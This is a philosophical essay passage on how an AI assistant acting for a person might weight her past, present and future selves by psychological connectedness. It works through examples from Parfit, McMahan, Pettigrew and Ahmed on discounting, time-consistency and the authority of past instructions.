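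Steuwer concludes that the main basis of concern is continuity, which doesn't fade over an ordinary life, so the whole life remains the proper unit for both prudence and morality. He says he accepts Parfit's claims about rationality and denies only that they have implications for moral theory. But by basing concern mainly on continuity, he rejects one of those claims, that concern may follow connectedness, so his argument won't persuade someone who still accepts it. The argument that a helper has no tie of its own to Alice's near selves avoids this problem, because it works even if Alice is entitled to care less about her distant selves.

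The torture example also covers only suffering. It is less obvious that people would care as much about a pleasant holiday they would take after developing Alzheimer's. McMahan thinks that even if someone's whole psychology were erased, the mere continuation of their consciousness would justify fear of imminent torture, but much weaker concern, if any, about future benefits.

### From welfare to values

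Nearly all of these cases concern how well someone's life goes. Even if they establish that an assistant should count Alice's pain at 75 as fully as her pain at 35, it doesn't follow that her opinions at 75 should count fully in decisions about how she lives at 35. Parents look after a child's teeth for the sake of the future adult, but they don't choose the child's music to suit that adult's taste. Alice has been harmed if she is poor at 75 because she went sailing, but it is much less clear that she has a complaint if she has merely become cautious and disapproves of having gone.

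In *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, Viganò (2023) proposes a way to respect a later self's values without predicting or weighting them. The present self must protect what any later self would need to pursue her own values, such as health, education, income and basic rights. A young athlete may train for a professional career, but she should also get an education in case she later wants a different life. Viganò presents this as a duty people owe to their own later selves, so applying it to an assistant would extend her argument. She adapts it from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future. Feinberg refused to extend that right to an adult's future self because he thought an adult's present autonomy takes precedence over their probable future good.

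Fernando, who wants to sign away a tenth of his pension to charity, is a difficult case for Viganò. The remaining nine tenths would probably let him live by whatever values he has in retirement, so signing seems compatible with the duty. But she also thinks later selves may abandon plans they no longer share, and this agreement would be binding. A pledge he could revoke would solve that problem, but then the retired Fernando could give the money to his children instead.

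## From which moment is connectedness measured?

The assistant's advice to Fernando about his pension also depends on which Fernando it measures connectedness from. Under value weighting, signing the charity agreement scored +4 when measured from today's Fernando, who rates signing at +6. Measured from the retired Fernando, who will rate it at −5, and with the same connectedness of 0.4, signing scores 0.4 × 6 − 5 = −2.6, so the assistant should advise against it.

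Both calculations are correct. Connectedness, like distance, is a relation between two points, so a stage has a weight only once someone chooses a reference stage to measure from. The sum that Hendrycks proposes also requires someone to choose first whose identity pattern sets the weights.

### Three ages, three viewpoints

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Alice comes into some money. Option A is to spend it on travel, and option B is to buy a house near her family. She would rate the options differently at different ages:

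| | Alice at 30 | Alice at 50 | Alice at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A (travel) | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Option B (house) | 2 | 6 | 9 |

Connectedness is 0.5 between 30 and 50, 0.6 between 50 and 70, and 0.2 between 30 and 70. Each stage has a connectedness of 1 with itself. Measured from 30, option A scores 10 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 12, and option B scores 2 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.8. The other viewpoints work the same way:

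| Measured from | Option A | Option B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice at 30 | 12 | 6.8 | A |
| Alice at 50 | 9 | 12.4 | B |
| Alice at 70 | 4.4 | 13 | B |
| All three, added | 25.4 | 32.2 | B |

These numbers are ratings, so Alice's opinion at 30 can still count when she is 50. If the assistant makes its decision when she is 30, the numbers could also stand for her well-being in each period.

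Suppose Alice told the assistant at 30 how to handle any money she came into. The assistant could measure connectedness from Alice at 30, because she gave the instruction then, as a lawyer might keep to the terms on which a client hired them. Option A then wins, whatever age Alice has reached. But people give instructions throughout their lives. The assistant would weight Alice at 70 by 0.2 when carrying out a savings plan she made at 30, and by 0.6 when carrying out a housing plan she made at 50, even if both plans drew on the same account.

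Measuring connectedness from the present stage avoids this, since there is only one present stage at a time. The recommendation then depends on when the money arrives. That is partly reasonable, because a woman of 50 should get advice that suits her at that age. But shifting weights may also lead the assistant to undo its own earlier work.

A more basic difficulty is that a person's present self may have no connection to some later selves. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, imagines a vet who can save only one of two newborn horses. Either would live for twenty years. Tammy's years would all be good, but Tommy's last year would be worth nothing to him. If a newborn horse is connected only to the next year of its life, the two have equally strong interests in being saved, yet the vet should clearly save Tammy. Similarly, if Alice at 30 had no connectedness to herself at 95, an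 assistant that measured connectedness from age 30 would have no reason to make her comfortable at 95, even if doing so required no sacrifice.

One could instead measure from the stage that the outcome affects, but most important decisions affect several stages. If the assistant measures each good from the stage that receives it, every weight is 1, because each stage is fully connected to itself. The formula becomes equal weighting, and B wins by 17 to 14. If the assistant measures everything from the most affected stage, it must choose between Alice at 70, who has 9 points at stake, and Alice at 30, who has 8. That one-point difference would decide whether B wins by 13 to 4.4 or A wins by 12 to 6.8.

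### Time-relative interests

Philosophers have worked through this problem in most detail in debates about death and abortion. In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan defines a time-relative interest as one that a person has at a particular time, and whose strength depends on their ties at that time to the self who would benefit.

Thomas suggests a way to quantify this. Suppose it is rational for you, considering only your own good, to be indifferent between a three-hour headache tomorrow and an equally painful two-hour headache today. Then you have a two-thirds *stake* in your welfare tomorrow. A stake has the same function as a connectedness weight measured from the present.

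In one of Thomas's cases, a doctor can save either Teddy, a newborn, or Robert, who is 20. Whoever survives will live to 60 and gain 10 units of welfare a year. As an illustration, Thomas gives a newborn a full stake in his first three years, a half stake in the next twelve and none after that. Teddy's interest in surviving is then 30 + 60 = 90 units. Robert has a full stake in his remaining 40 years, so his interest is 400 units and the doctor should save him.

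Now suppose that both patients will live another twenty years without treatment, but the doctor must treat one of them today. Robert's interest is again stronger when measured today, because Teddy has no stake in anything after age 15. In twenty years, though, Teddy will be 20 and have forty years to lose, worth 400 units, while Robert will be 40 and have twenty years to lose, worth 200. A doctor who treated Robert would then regret it without having learned anything new.

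Thomas reports that another philosopher, Joseph Millum, would measure interests at the time of death. That works here, but suppose the treatment would fill Teddy's first year with suffering. This suffering is a reason against treating him, but a calculation based on his interests at 20 would omit it. Thomas concludes that the right measure must combine interests at different times.

McMahan's rule for prenatal injury is a combination of this kind. He counted every interest that an act affects, present or future, because counting only a fetus's weak present interests would imply that a drug that painlessly damaged it for life did it hardly any harm. The injury frustrates strong interests that the injured person will have for decades. Abortion prevents those later interests from arising, so it frustrates only the weak present ones.

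He gives an example where this explanation fails. A pregnant woman refuses folic acid and takes daily saunas, and her daughter is born with spina bifida. Because of the condition, the daughter meets different people, takes up different work, and marries and has children with someone she would not otherwise have met. Most of what she cares about as an adult would be missing from the healthier life, so she may never have reason to regret the injury, although her mother clearly acted wrongly.

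A weaker version of this happens to most people. McMahan, in *Early Death and Later Suffering*, describes a woman of 60 who would have achieved more and had better relationships if she had gone to a different university. She is still glad she went where she did, because the other life would not have included the people she loves. This is a strong reason not to use a future stage as the reference when the choice will shape that stage. If Aneri joins the police, she will probably approve later, but partly because police training will have given her the values by which she judges the choice.

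### Adding viewpoints and counting the strongest

If interests at many times count, the assistant needs a way to combine them. Adding them up favors the middle of a life, even though it looks impartial. In Alice's example, adding the three viewpoints gives Alice at 30 a total weight of 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7, Alice at 50 a total of 0.5 + 1 + 0.6 = 2.1, and Alice at 70 a total of 0.2 + 0.6 + 1 = 1.8. Alice at 50 gets the most weight only because she has a fairly close stage on either side. If Alice learned that she would live to 90, and her connectedness at 90 was 0.6 with 70 and 0.2 with 50, the total for 70 would rise to 2.4 and the total for 50 only to 2.3. Alice at 70 would then get the most weight, though neither stage had changed. Averaging the viewpoints wouldn't help, because it divides every total by the same number.

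Thomas finds a similar distortion in David Lewis's theory of overlapping persons. Lewis imagined a Methuselah who lives for 969 years, with psychological links that reach at most 137 years in either direction. On Lewis's theory, this life contains many overlapping persons. Only one of them includes the first year, while many include the hundredth. Adding up the welfare of all these persons would therefore make the hundredth year enormously more important than the first.

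The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell raises an over-counting objection to adding up the interests a person has had in their future at different times. Suppose one person dies at 20 and another at 40, and each would otherwise have had twenty more equally happy years. The person who dies at 40 has had twice as long to have an interest in those years, and many of those interests were stronger, because an adult is more closely connected to their future than an infant is. Adding them up makes the death at 40 much worse, though both people lose the same amount of good life. If the second person had instead come into existence a year before dying, fully formed as an apparent 39-year-old, most of those interests would never have existed, and the death would count for much less even though the loss would be the same.

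Chappell proposes counting only the strongest interest a person ever has in an event. Weaker interests in the same event are absorbed into it and add no extra weight. A person's interest in an event is usually strongest when the event happens, so how long they have already lived normally makes no difference. With prenatal injury, the interest is strongest later, and the adult's interest in being uninjured replaces the fetus's weak interest.

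This solves the over-counting problem, but it removes most of the discount for weak connectedness. Alice's strongest interest in a good she enjoys at 70 is the one she has at 70, when her connectedness to the person enjoying it is 1. The same is true of goods she enjoys at 30 and 50. If the assistant considers each good separately, every stage therefore gets full weight, and B wins by 17 to 14, as under equal weighting. The assistant could instead treat the whole choice as one event and follow the stage with the strongest overall interest in it. That stage would be Alice at 70, because B leads by 8.6 from her viewpoint then, while A leads by 5.2 from her viewpoint at 30. But the assistant would then ignore her viewpoints at 30 and 50.

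In *The Ethics of Killing*, a review of McMahan's book of the same name, McKerlie (2005) makes a related objection to McMahan's own rule. Time-relative interests had distinctive implications because they isolated the fetus from the goods and evils of its later life. Once future interests also count, the rule gives nearly the same answers in most cases as counting a person's interests without a discount. This is a serious problem for the connectedness proposal too, because Alice's interests at 70 will be at full strength when she reaches that age, whatever her assistant does with the money.

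The discount could still matter when a choice determines which later interests will exist. In these cases, Nils Holtug objects to counting only the interests that people actually come to have, although his own book also makes self-interest weaken as continuity and connectedness do, according to a *Review of Persons, Interests, and Justice*. Thomas explains the difficulty with Teddy and Robert. If the doctor saves Robert, Teddy never has more than a weak interest in living, so saving Robert was right. If the doctor saves Teddy, Teddy grows up and acquires strong interests, so saving Teddy was permissible. What the doctor ought to do therefore depends on what the doctor does, so counting only actual interests doesn't help the doctor decide.

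McMahan agrees that such a view is untenable and denies holding it. He distinguishes *independent* interests, which will exist whatever one chooses, from *dependent* ones, which exist only if one makes a particular choice. Alice's interest in being free of pain at 70 is independent of what she does with the money. Aneri's future enthusiasm for police work is dependent, because she will have it only if she trains. He sketches an asymmetric rule for dependent interests. Future suffering counts fully, but future benefits give us a reason to act only to the extent that the person already has an interest in them. The rule would discount the enjoyment Aneri might get from police work, but not any misery it might cause her.

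That is a plausible compromise, but McKerlie points out that McMahan has no satisfying explanation of why harms and benefits should differ in this way. Any such explanation would come from some other idea, which would provide most of the justification for the difference.

McMahan's account also produces rankings that go in a circle. McMahan, in *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account*, discusses an example by Tim Campbell with two newborns, Alex and Ben:

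| | Outcome X | Outcome Y | Outcome Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex dies at | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Ben dies at | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Y is better than X, because Alex gains thirty years and Ben loses nothing. Z is better than Y, because at 30 Alex will have a strong interest in forty more years, while the newborn Ben has almost no interest in his eighty. But X is better than Z, because both are newborns in that comparison and Ben would live longer. McMahan accepts that these rankings form a circle, since he thinks the same years of life matter more in some comparisons than in others. When all three outcomes are available, he thinks there is a strong case for Y. An assistant that compared plans two at a time would need a further rule like this to settle on one when its rankings formed a circle.

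### Averaging the selves' values

Pettigrew treats a person's selves like members of a group who must make a joint decision. For each way the world might turn out, the rule takes a weighted average of the utilities of the person's past, present and future selves:

**group utility = w₁ × U₁ + w₂ × U₂ + … + wₙ × Uₙ**

The U's are the utilities of the different selves, and the w's are the weights, which add up to 1. The person then multiplies each outcome's group utility by how likely they now think the outcome is, adds the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total.

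Only the values are averaged in this way, because everyone's beliefs are meant to match the same facts. If you decide for a group, nobody has grounds to complain that you used your own best-informed beliefs, but the others can complain if you use only your own values. Your present beliefs should also already take account of what you believed before and what you expect to believe later.

The selves' utilities need a common scale because a utility function represents only how someone's preferences compare with one another, and doubling every number in it represents those preferences equally well. Suppose we double the ratings of Alice at 30, to 20 for travel and 4 for the house. Her preferences haven't changed, but with equal weights travel now wins 24 to 19 instead of losing 14 to 17. Some philosophers doubt that there is a fact about which scale is right, even for two selves of the same person.

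A simple remedy is to set each self's worst option to 0 and best to 1. With equal weights, the house then wins by two selves to one. But this gives the mild preference of Alice at 50, who rated the options 4 and 6, as much influence as the strong preference of Alice at 30, who rated them 10 and 2.

The result can also depend on how finely the person describes the possibilities. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* or stay at home, which both rate at 0. Maura would rate a biopic of the president at 3 and a political drama at −5, and Noni's ratings are the reverse. Maura is 75% confident that the film is a biopic, and Noni is 75% confident that it is a drama. Each expects 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1 from going, so their average is also 1 and going is better than staying at home. But if they first average their ratings for each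 kind of film, both kinds get (3 − 5)/2 = −1, and staying at home is better. Pettigrew admits that the rule for changing selves can produce the same kind of reversal, though he argues that the problem can be solved.

Someone also has to set the weights. With the original ratings, equal weights favour the house, but travel wins if 8 times the weight on Alice at 30 is more than 2 times the weight on Alice at 50 plus 9 times the weight on Alice at 70. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, observes that the only rational limit the rule itself puts on the weights is that they add up to 1. Almost any choice Fernando makes about his pension could therefore be described as following the rule.

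If we use connectedness to set the weights, as Pettigrew suggests, we again have to choose a reference stage. If we take the connectedness figures from Alice at 30 and rescale them to add up to 1, the weights are about 0.59, 0.29 and 0.12, and travel wins by 7.1 to 4. If we take them from Alice at 50, the house wins by 5.9 to 4.3. Letting Alice choose the weights wouldn't avoid the problem, because she might choose differently at each age.

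Burri also doubts that closeness to the current self is the right basis for the weights. She imagines Fernanda, who wants to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits but knows that when she retires she will prefer to give it to charity. If Fernando should bind himself to give because his present self counts most, then Fernanda should bind herself to buy the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give Fernanda's later values more weight because they are morally better. Pettigrew's rule allows this, but an assistant that set the weights this way would have to judge which of Fernanda's selves had the better values, and Fernanda might not want it to.

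## Do the weights stay consistent as time passes?

An assistant that measures connectedness from the present stage has to keep changing its weights as time passes. Ahmed argued in 2018 that this makes discounting by connectedness self-defeating, because someone who discounts her future this way will accept trades that leave her worse off on some days and better off on none. He was arguing against Parfit's claim that such discounting can be rational, but the argument applies equally to an assistant that uses the same weights to trade on someone's behalf.

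The argument is about well-being, and it assumes that Alice is certain to receive whatever she chooses. Her preference for earlier goods therefore can't come from a fear of dying first.

### Three kinds of consistency

Suppose that on Monday Alice would swap one unit of well-being on Thursday for anything above 0.8 units on Wednesday. Then 0.8 is her *discount factor* for the wait from Wednesday to Thursday. A lower factor means more impatience. The argument uses three conditions on these factors:

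| Condition | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay-consistency | Seen from one date, equal delays have equal factors | On Monday, Tuesday-to-Wednesday has the same factor as Wednesday-to-Thursday |
| Stationarity | The pattern of discounting is the same at every date | Tuesday-to-Wednesday has the same factor on Monday as Wednesday-to-Thursday has on Tuesday |
| Time-consistency | A delay keeps its factor as it gets closer | Wednesday-to-Thursday has the same factor on Monday as on Tuesday |

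Callender reports in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, drawing on work by the economist Yoram Halevy, that any two of these conditions imply the third. If a person meets all three, they discount exponentially, meaning that each extra day removes the same proportion of a good's value. Callender uses "stationarity" for delay-consistency and "invariance" for what Ahmed calls stationarity.

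### Why mixed links cause trouble

In Ahmed's model, each psychological link has a constant chance of breaking, so each kind of link decays exponentially. But some kinds decay faster than others. He supposes that Alice loses half of her memories and a fifth of her character traits each day, and that the two kinds count equally towards connectedness. The rates are far too fast to be realistic, but they make the effect easy to see:

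| Days from now | Memories left | Traits left | Connectedness | Factor for waiting one more day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.445 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.512 | 0.319 | 0.74 |

The factor for a one-day wait is 0.68 if the wait starts tomorrow and 0.72 if it starts a day later, so Alice is delay-inconsistent. Each factor is an average of 0.5 (the proportion of memories that survive a day) and 0.8 (the proportion of traits), weighted by each kind's share of the remaining connectedness. Memories make up 38% of it after one day but only 28% after two. As memories disappear, the factor rises towards 0.8. Ahmed compares this to a lump of polonium and uranium, which loses atoms quickly until most of the polonium has gone.

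He proves that the same thing happens however many kinds of link there are and whatever positive weights they have, as long as at least two kinds decay at different rates. A designer therefore can't fix the problem by giving more weight to traits and less to memories.

If Alice's discounting is also stationary, she will apply the same table on Tuesday, counting from Tuesday. The wait from Wednesday to Thursday had a factor of 0.72 on Monday, when it was two days away, but on Tuesday it is one day away, so its factor is 0.68.

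### The trades

Ahmed exaggerates the factors to show how this could hurt Alice. Suppose a one-day wait has a factor of 0.8 if it starts in two days and 0.2 if it starts tomorrow. Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday.

On Monday, someone offers her 30 extra units on Thursday in exchange for 20 on Wednesday. She values the 30 at 0.8 × 30 = 24 Wednesday units, so she accepts. On Tuesday, they offer her 10 extra units on Wednesday in exchange for 40 on Thursday. She now values the 40 at 0.2 × 40 = 8 Wednesday units, so she accepts again.

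| | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 60 |
| After Monday's trade | 40 | 90 |
| After Tuesday's trade | 50 | 50 |

She has lost 10 units on each day. She would make the first trade even if she foresaw the second offer. On Monday, she would know that she will accept Tuesday's offer in any case, so refusing the first trade would leave her with 70 and 20. On Monday, she values that at 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 86, but she values the 50 and 50 she gets from making both trades at 50 + 0.8 × 50 = 90.

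The size of the loss depends on how far the factor moves. If it falls only from 0.72 to 0.68, a trader could get Alice to give up 20 units on Wednesday for 28 on Thursday, and then 29 on Thursday for 19.9 on Wednesday. She would end up with 59.9 units on Wednesday and 59 on Thursday, a small loss on both days. A trader would have to repeat the trades many times to do her much harm.

### Adding continuity

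Giving continuity a fixed share of the weight makes the factors less steady, even though continuity doesn't fade over an ordinary life. The fixed share works like a link that never decays, so it adds one more decay rate to the mixture.

Suppose that all of Alice's links decay at the same rate, by half each day. If connectedness alone sets the weights, each extra day of waiting multiplies them by 0.5, so they are consistent over time. Now suppose that continuity supplies a fifth of today's weight and that this share stays fixed. The weights for the next three days become 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The factor is now 0.67 from the first day to the second and 0.75 from the second to the third, an inconsistency that comes entirely from the fixed share.

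Ahmed considers two other roles for continuity. If it is only a precondition for caring about a future self at all, it makes no difference within a life, because Alice is continuous with all of her later selves. Alice could instead weight each future day by her confidence that she will still be continuous with the person who exists then. This weighting can be delay-consistent, but it doesn't justify discounting a future she is sure of having, which is what Parfit wanted to defend.

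A defender might also reply that nobody knows how fast their memories and traits decay, and that people who assume their links disappear at one steady overall rate will be consistent. Ahmed answers that a standard of rationality shouldn't stop working when someone learns more about themselves, and that knowing that character outlasts everyday memories is enough to make the weights inconsistent. An assistant that estimated each kind of link separately would know this.

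### Pettigrew's reply

Pettigrew rejects Ahmed's premise that rationality requires stationarity. Ahmed had asked why the date should affect how much Alice cares about her next day. Pettigrew answers that some days leave stronger memories than others. If 1 March is uneventful, Alice will have forgotten most of it by 2 March. If her first child is born on 1 September, she will still remember it vividly on 2 September, so she is more strongly connected to her next-day self and has reason to discount that self less.

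This answers the question, but it doesn't protect Alice from the trades. To be safe, she must be time-consistent, so if her factors rise with distance, her patience has to grow at exactly the right pace. Ahmed gives an example of someone whose patience does. At first, a good loses a third of its value to her if it is delayed from day 1 to day 2, and a tenth if it is delayed from day 8 to day 9. A week later, when day 8 is tomorrow, the delay from day 8 to day 9 still removes only a tenth, so her view of it hasn't changed. Births and new jobs don't happen on a schedule that would produce this pattern.

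*The Prudential Rationality of Risking Traumatic Brain Injury in Dangerous Sport* (2025) defends athletes who discount their distant selves, and argues that this defense requires only that non-stationary discounting be permissible. That seems hasty, because most non-stationary patterns are exploitable too.

Pettigrew accepts that a repaired version of the objection is stronger. If a person's days are all much alike, their discounting could be stationary and delay-inconsistent, and therefore time-inconsistent. Anyone who is time-inconsistent can be exploited. If exploitable people are irrational, then discounting by connectedness makes at least some people irrational.

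He therefore denies that being exploitable is irrational. In his example, a friend has spare tickets to two musicals, *Hamilton* and *In the Heights*. In the morning you prefer *Hamilton*, so you pay a little for it rather than take *In the Heights* for free. By the afternoon you prefer *In the Heights*, so you pay again to switch to the ticket you could have had for free. Anyone whose preferences change can be exploited this way, so if exploitability were irrational, every change of preference would be too.

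He gives several reasons for thinking it isn't. You may never meet anyone who makes both offers, and no steadier set of preferences would serve you better in every situation. If you had preferred *In the Heights* all day, you would have saved money here. But if the friend had offered only one choice, in the morning, you would have taken the ticket you actually wanted less at the time.

Pettigrew also compares the case to a well-known argument about beliefs. If your degrees of belief break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can sell you bets that lose money whatever happens. Some philosophers say the loss matters because it reveals an inconsistency in your beliefs. But we already know that your morning and afternoon preferences conflict, and the question is whether that conflict is irrational. Another defence is that beliefs that break the laws lead to worse results on average across all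 the bets you might face. Calculating that average requires one fixed measure of how good each result is, which someone whose values change doesn't have.

The last of these points is persuasive when values change, as when police training changes what Aneri wants from a job, but it is less persuasive in Ahmed's own case. Alice's tastes are the same on Monday and Tuesday, and on both days she prefers 60 and 60 to 50 and 50. Only her distance from Wednesday and Thursday has changed. Pettigrew could say that her concern for those days has changed with it, and that concern may change as legitimately as taste. That might show that Alice isn't irrational, but it is a weak excuse for an assistant whose job is to make her life go well, since all her selves would prefer the result the assistant gave up.

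The point that you may never meet the trader is also weaker for an assistant, because it may make thousands of purchases using the same rule. Sellers could learn that rule without knowing anything about Alice. Ahmed mentions a possible everyday example, annual gym memberships that many people pay for and then hardly use, though he notes that overconfidence may explain those instead.

### Recomputing the weights or fixing them

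Ahmed's table becomes more realistic if each step is five years instead of a day. Suppose Alice is 35 and her assistant can put some money into one of two accounts. The first pays out when she is 45 and would give her 70 units of well-being then. The second pays out when she is 50 and would give her 100.

| | Pays out at 45 | Pays out at 50 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights measured from 35 | 0.445 × 70 = 31.2 | 0.319 × 100 = 31.9 | Wait until 50 |
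| Weights measured from 40 | 0.65 × 70 = 45.5 | 0.445 × 100 = 44.5 | Take it at 45 |

An assistant that recomputes the weights will choose the later account when Alice is 35 and move the money when she is 40, even though neither her plans nor the accounts have changed. It would do so even if the move lowered her well-being by one unit. If the assistant could foresee the reversal, it would have a reason at 35 to lock the money away, and then a reason at 40 to look for a way to unlock it.

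An assistant that fixes the weights when Alice is 35 will leave the money where it is. Under welfare weighting, it still wouldn't neglect her at 50, because only the ratios between the weights affect its choices, and by then her younger selves have no more well-being to gain. It would be more patient on her behalf than an assistant that recomputes the weights, using a factor of 0.74 for the next five years instead of 0.65.

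Fixed weights are much harder to accept under value weighting, because the assistant would be serving someone who had less and less in common with its user. Alice's values at 35 keep a weight of 1, while her values at 50 get 0.32. Ignoring her other selves, the assistant would side with the 35-year-old in any conflict unless the 50-year-old now giving it instructions felt more than three times as strongly. At 75, she would have to feel almost twelve times as strongly as her 35-year-old self.

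Fixing the weights at age 35 is also arbitrary if the only reason is that she installed the assistant then. Pettigrew thinks the only principled fixed weights are equal ones, but he objects to those too. Suppose you live in an oppressive society, and your past, present and future selves would each rate life there at 4. If you campaign for change, all three would rate the result at 5, for a total of 15. If you train yourself to like the oppression, your future self will rate life there at 8 and the other two will still rate it at 4, for a total of 16. With equal weights, adapting is therefore the better choice. Pettigrew finds this intolerable, so he gives more weight to the present self and to selves with similar values. But the present self changes, so the weights have to change too, and he accepts the reversals that follow.

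### Weights that level off

A designer could avoid the reversals by replacing measured connectedness with an exponential curve, but consistency doesn't guarantee good advice. Callender points out that an exponential discounter may care about little beyond the present moment and stick to a ruinous plan. Even at a modest rate, with each year's weight 90% of the last, Alice at 35 would give herself at 95 a weight of about 0.002. An assistant using that weight would let her suffer 500 hours of pain at 95 to spare her one hour now.

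Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, raises the same difficulty about duties to rescue other people. Lloyd thinks these duties are stronger towards people who are closer to us in time. But if they weakened exponentially, at some distance it would be better to save one person today than a billion people in the future. Lloyd finds this extremely implausible and concludes that the strength of the duty must level off above zero. On this view, closeness in time, like friendship, creates a special obligation on top of a general duty to save anyone, and the general duty doesn't fade.

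The same idea fits a single life quite well. If Alice's weight on any later self never fell below 0.2, an hour of pain now could outweigh at most five hours of pain later. But a floor has the same effect as a fixed share for continuity, so it brings back the inconsistency and the trades.

Lloyd accepts the inconsistency and defends it with an example. A morally perfect man is setting up a charity. His wife is an archaeologist, so he wants it to fund a museum for her discoveries. A reliable oracle tells him that she will die in a few decades and that he will then marry a cancer researcher. When he remarries, he will have a strong reason to fund cancer research, but today he has a reason to write a charter that his later self can't change. His obligations conflict over time, but he makes no mistake at either time. Lloyd suggests that the best solution may be a partial commitment that reserves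 some of the money for the museum and leaves the rest free.

Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, also argue that inconsistency need not be a sign of confusion. They hold that a properly forward-looking person cares about their overall well-being in every future period, not just their enjoyment in it, and that such a person is necessarily time-inconsistent.

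These arguments help Alice more than they help her assistant. The man's obligations change because he has a new wife, and Alice's concern may change because she has become a different stage of herself, with different near selves. The assistant has no such tie to her near selves, so it has no changing obligation of its own that would excuse a reversal.

Callender concludes that non-exponential discounting is often rational. Greene, in *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, agrees that non-exponential discounting is permissible if any discounting is, but defends zero discounting as the standard. Zero discounting has a practical advantage for an assistant looking after Alice's well-being, because it meets all three consistency conditions without neglecting her at 95. Pettigrew's objection about learning to like oppression also doesn't apply to it, as long as the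 assistant distinguishes approving of one's life from doing well.

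## How much authority do past selves keep?

A past self can gain no more well-being, so its only claim on an assistant comes from what it valued or asked for. Someone who leaves an instruction for the distant future expects it to bind a person with different memories and perhaps different values. If the instruction's force depends on psychological connectedness, it should weaken as that connectedness declines. Parfit thought that commitments might weaken in this way, but his most famous example of a commitment suggests the opposite.

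### The Russian's promise

Parfit imagines a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that, if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks for her consent to revoke the document and says that he releases her from the promise.

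Normally that would be enough. If a general orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to disregard any later contrary order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Parfit allows an exception when something clouds a person's judgement. If you ask a friend never to give you cigarettes, you can't cancel the request by begging for one. Alice's midnight order for fast food may be a mild case. But the Russian is thinking clearly. His wife can consider herself still bound only if she believes she made her promise to someone else, the young man she married. The older man then couldn't release her, just as a dead friend's children couldn't release her from a promise to the friend.

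So weak connectedness preserves the wife's promise, but it weakens commitments that a person makes to others. In *Later selves and moral principles*, an earlier essay with the first version of this story, Parfit suggests it is more plausible that a promise no longer binds someone who has only weak links to the self who made it. He adds that reductionism doesn't entail this, because later selves might inherit commitments, as some people think children do from their parents.

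An assistant that had taken the young man's instruction would have two roles. Like the wife, it received the instruction from him, but it also manages the affairs of the older man, whom he wanted to bind. Connectedness supports opposite answers in the two roles, so measuring it more accurately wouldn't resolve the conflict. The formula reflects only the second role because it takes the present stage as its reference. An assistant following it would revoke the document more readily the less the older man shared with the younger one.

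Parfit also describes how the wife sees her situation more than he proves her right. She loves the young man and not the cynic he became. Our sympathy for her may depend partly on our approval of giving the land to the peasants. If the young man had been a reactionary who made her promise never to let him give the land away, and he became a socialist at fifty, few people would admire her for refusing to let him do it.

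### Blandine's debt to her past selves

Pettigrew gives the example of Blandine, who for years wanted to be a musician in a band and valued the emotional side of life above everything else. Two weeks ago her values flipped, and she now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join their band and a university offers her a place. The question is whether her old ambition should count at all. The philosopher Richard Brandt held that past desires should get no weight.

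Parfit, similarly, wanted most of all to be a poet between the ages of 7 and 24. He never decided that poetry mattered less, but he thought most people would find it hard to believe that he still had a strong reason to write poems. He found it plausible that people who change their minds about what is worthwhile can ignore the old desire, unless they regard the change as a corruption. Sometimes it is a corruption, and he gives the example of the many poets who make worse and worse choices in successive editions of their *Selected Poems*.

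The connectedness formula handles Blandine's case badly because her old ambition, like Alice's first instruction about fast food, is too recent to have lost much weight. Suppose her earlier self has a weight of 0.9 and rated the band 10 and physics 2, while she now rates them 1 and 8. The band scores 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and physics scores 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 9.8, so the assistant would advise her to join a band she no longer wants to be in. A designer could avoid this by measuring only shared values, but then a past self would get little weight when it disagreed with the present one, which is the only time its weight matters.

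Pettigrew bases the claims of past selves on debts that later selves owe them. In his first example, Roshni's late grandmother worked long hours to pay for Roshni's mother's schooling and later gave up her own hobbies to teach Roshni. Roshni leans slightly against going to university, but she knows her grandmother wanted her to go, and it seems reasonable for her to let that decide the matter. Blandine's earlier selves also made sacrifices. They gave up time with friends to practise and study, and without that work she wouldn't have a place to study physics. Pettigrew concludes that a self who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by past selves must give their preferences some weight. He counts such a debt as a kind of connection between selves, though it is not one of Parfit's direct links and needn't fade as memories do.

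One might object that Roshni's grandmother died with her values intact, whereas Blandine abandoned hers. Pettigrew replies that if a person is a series of selves, Blandine's earlier selves also ceased to exist with their values intact. The philosopher Robert Nozick's libertarian objection to principles of this kind is that you can't throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. Pettigrew answers that an obligation can exist even if nobody may enforce it. He also imagines a group of people trapped in a situation where they take turns being the only one who can make decisions. Whoever is deciding should consider the others' preferences, although nobody agreed to the arrangement.

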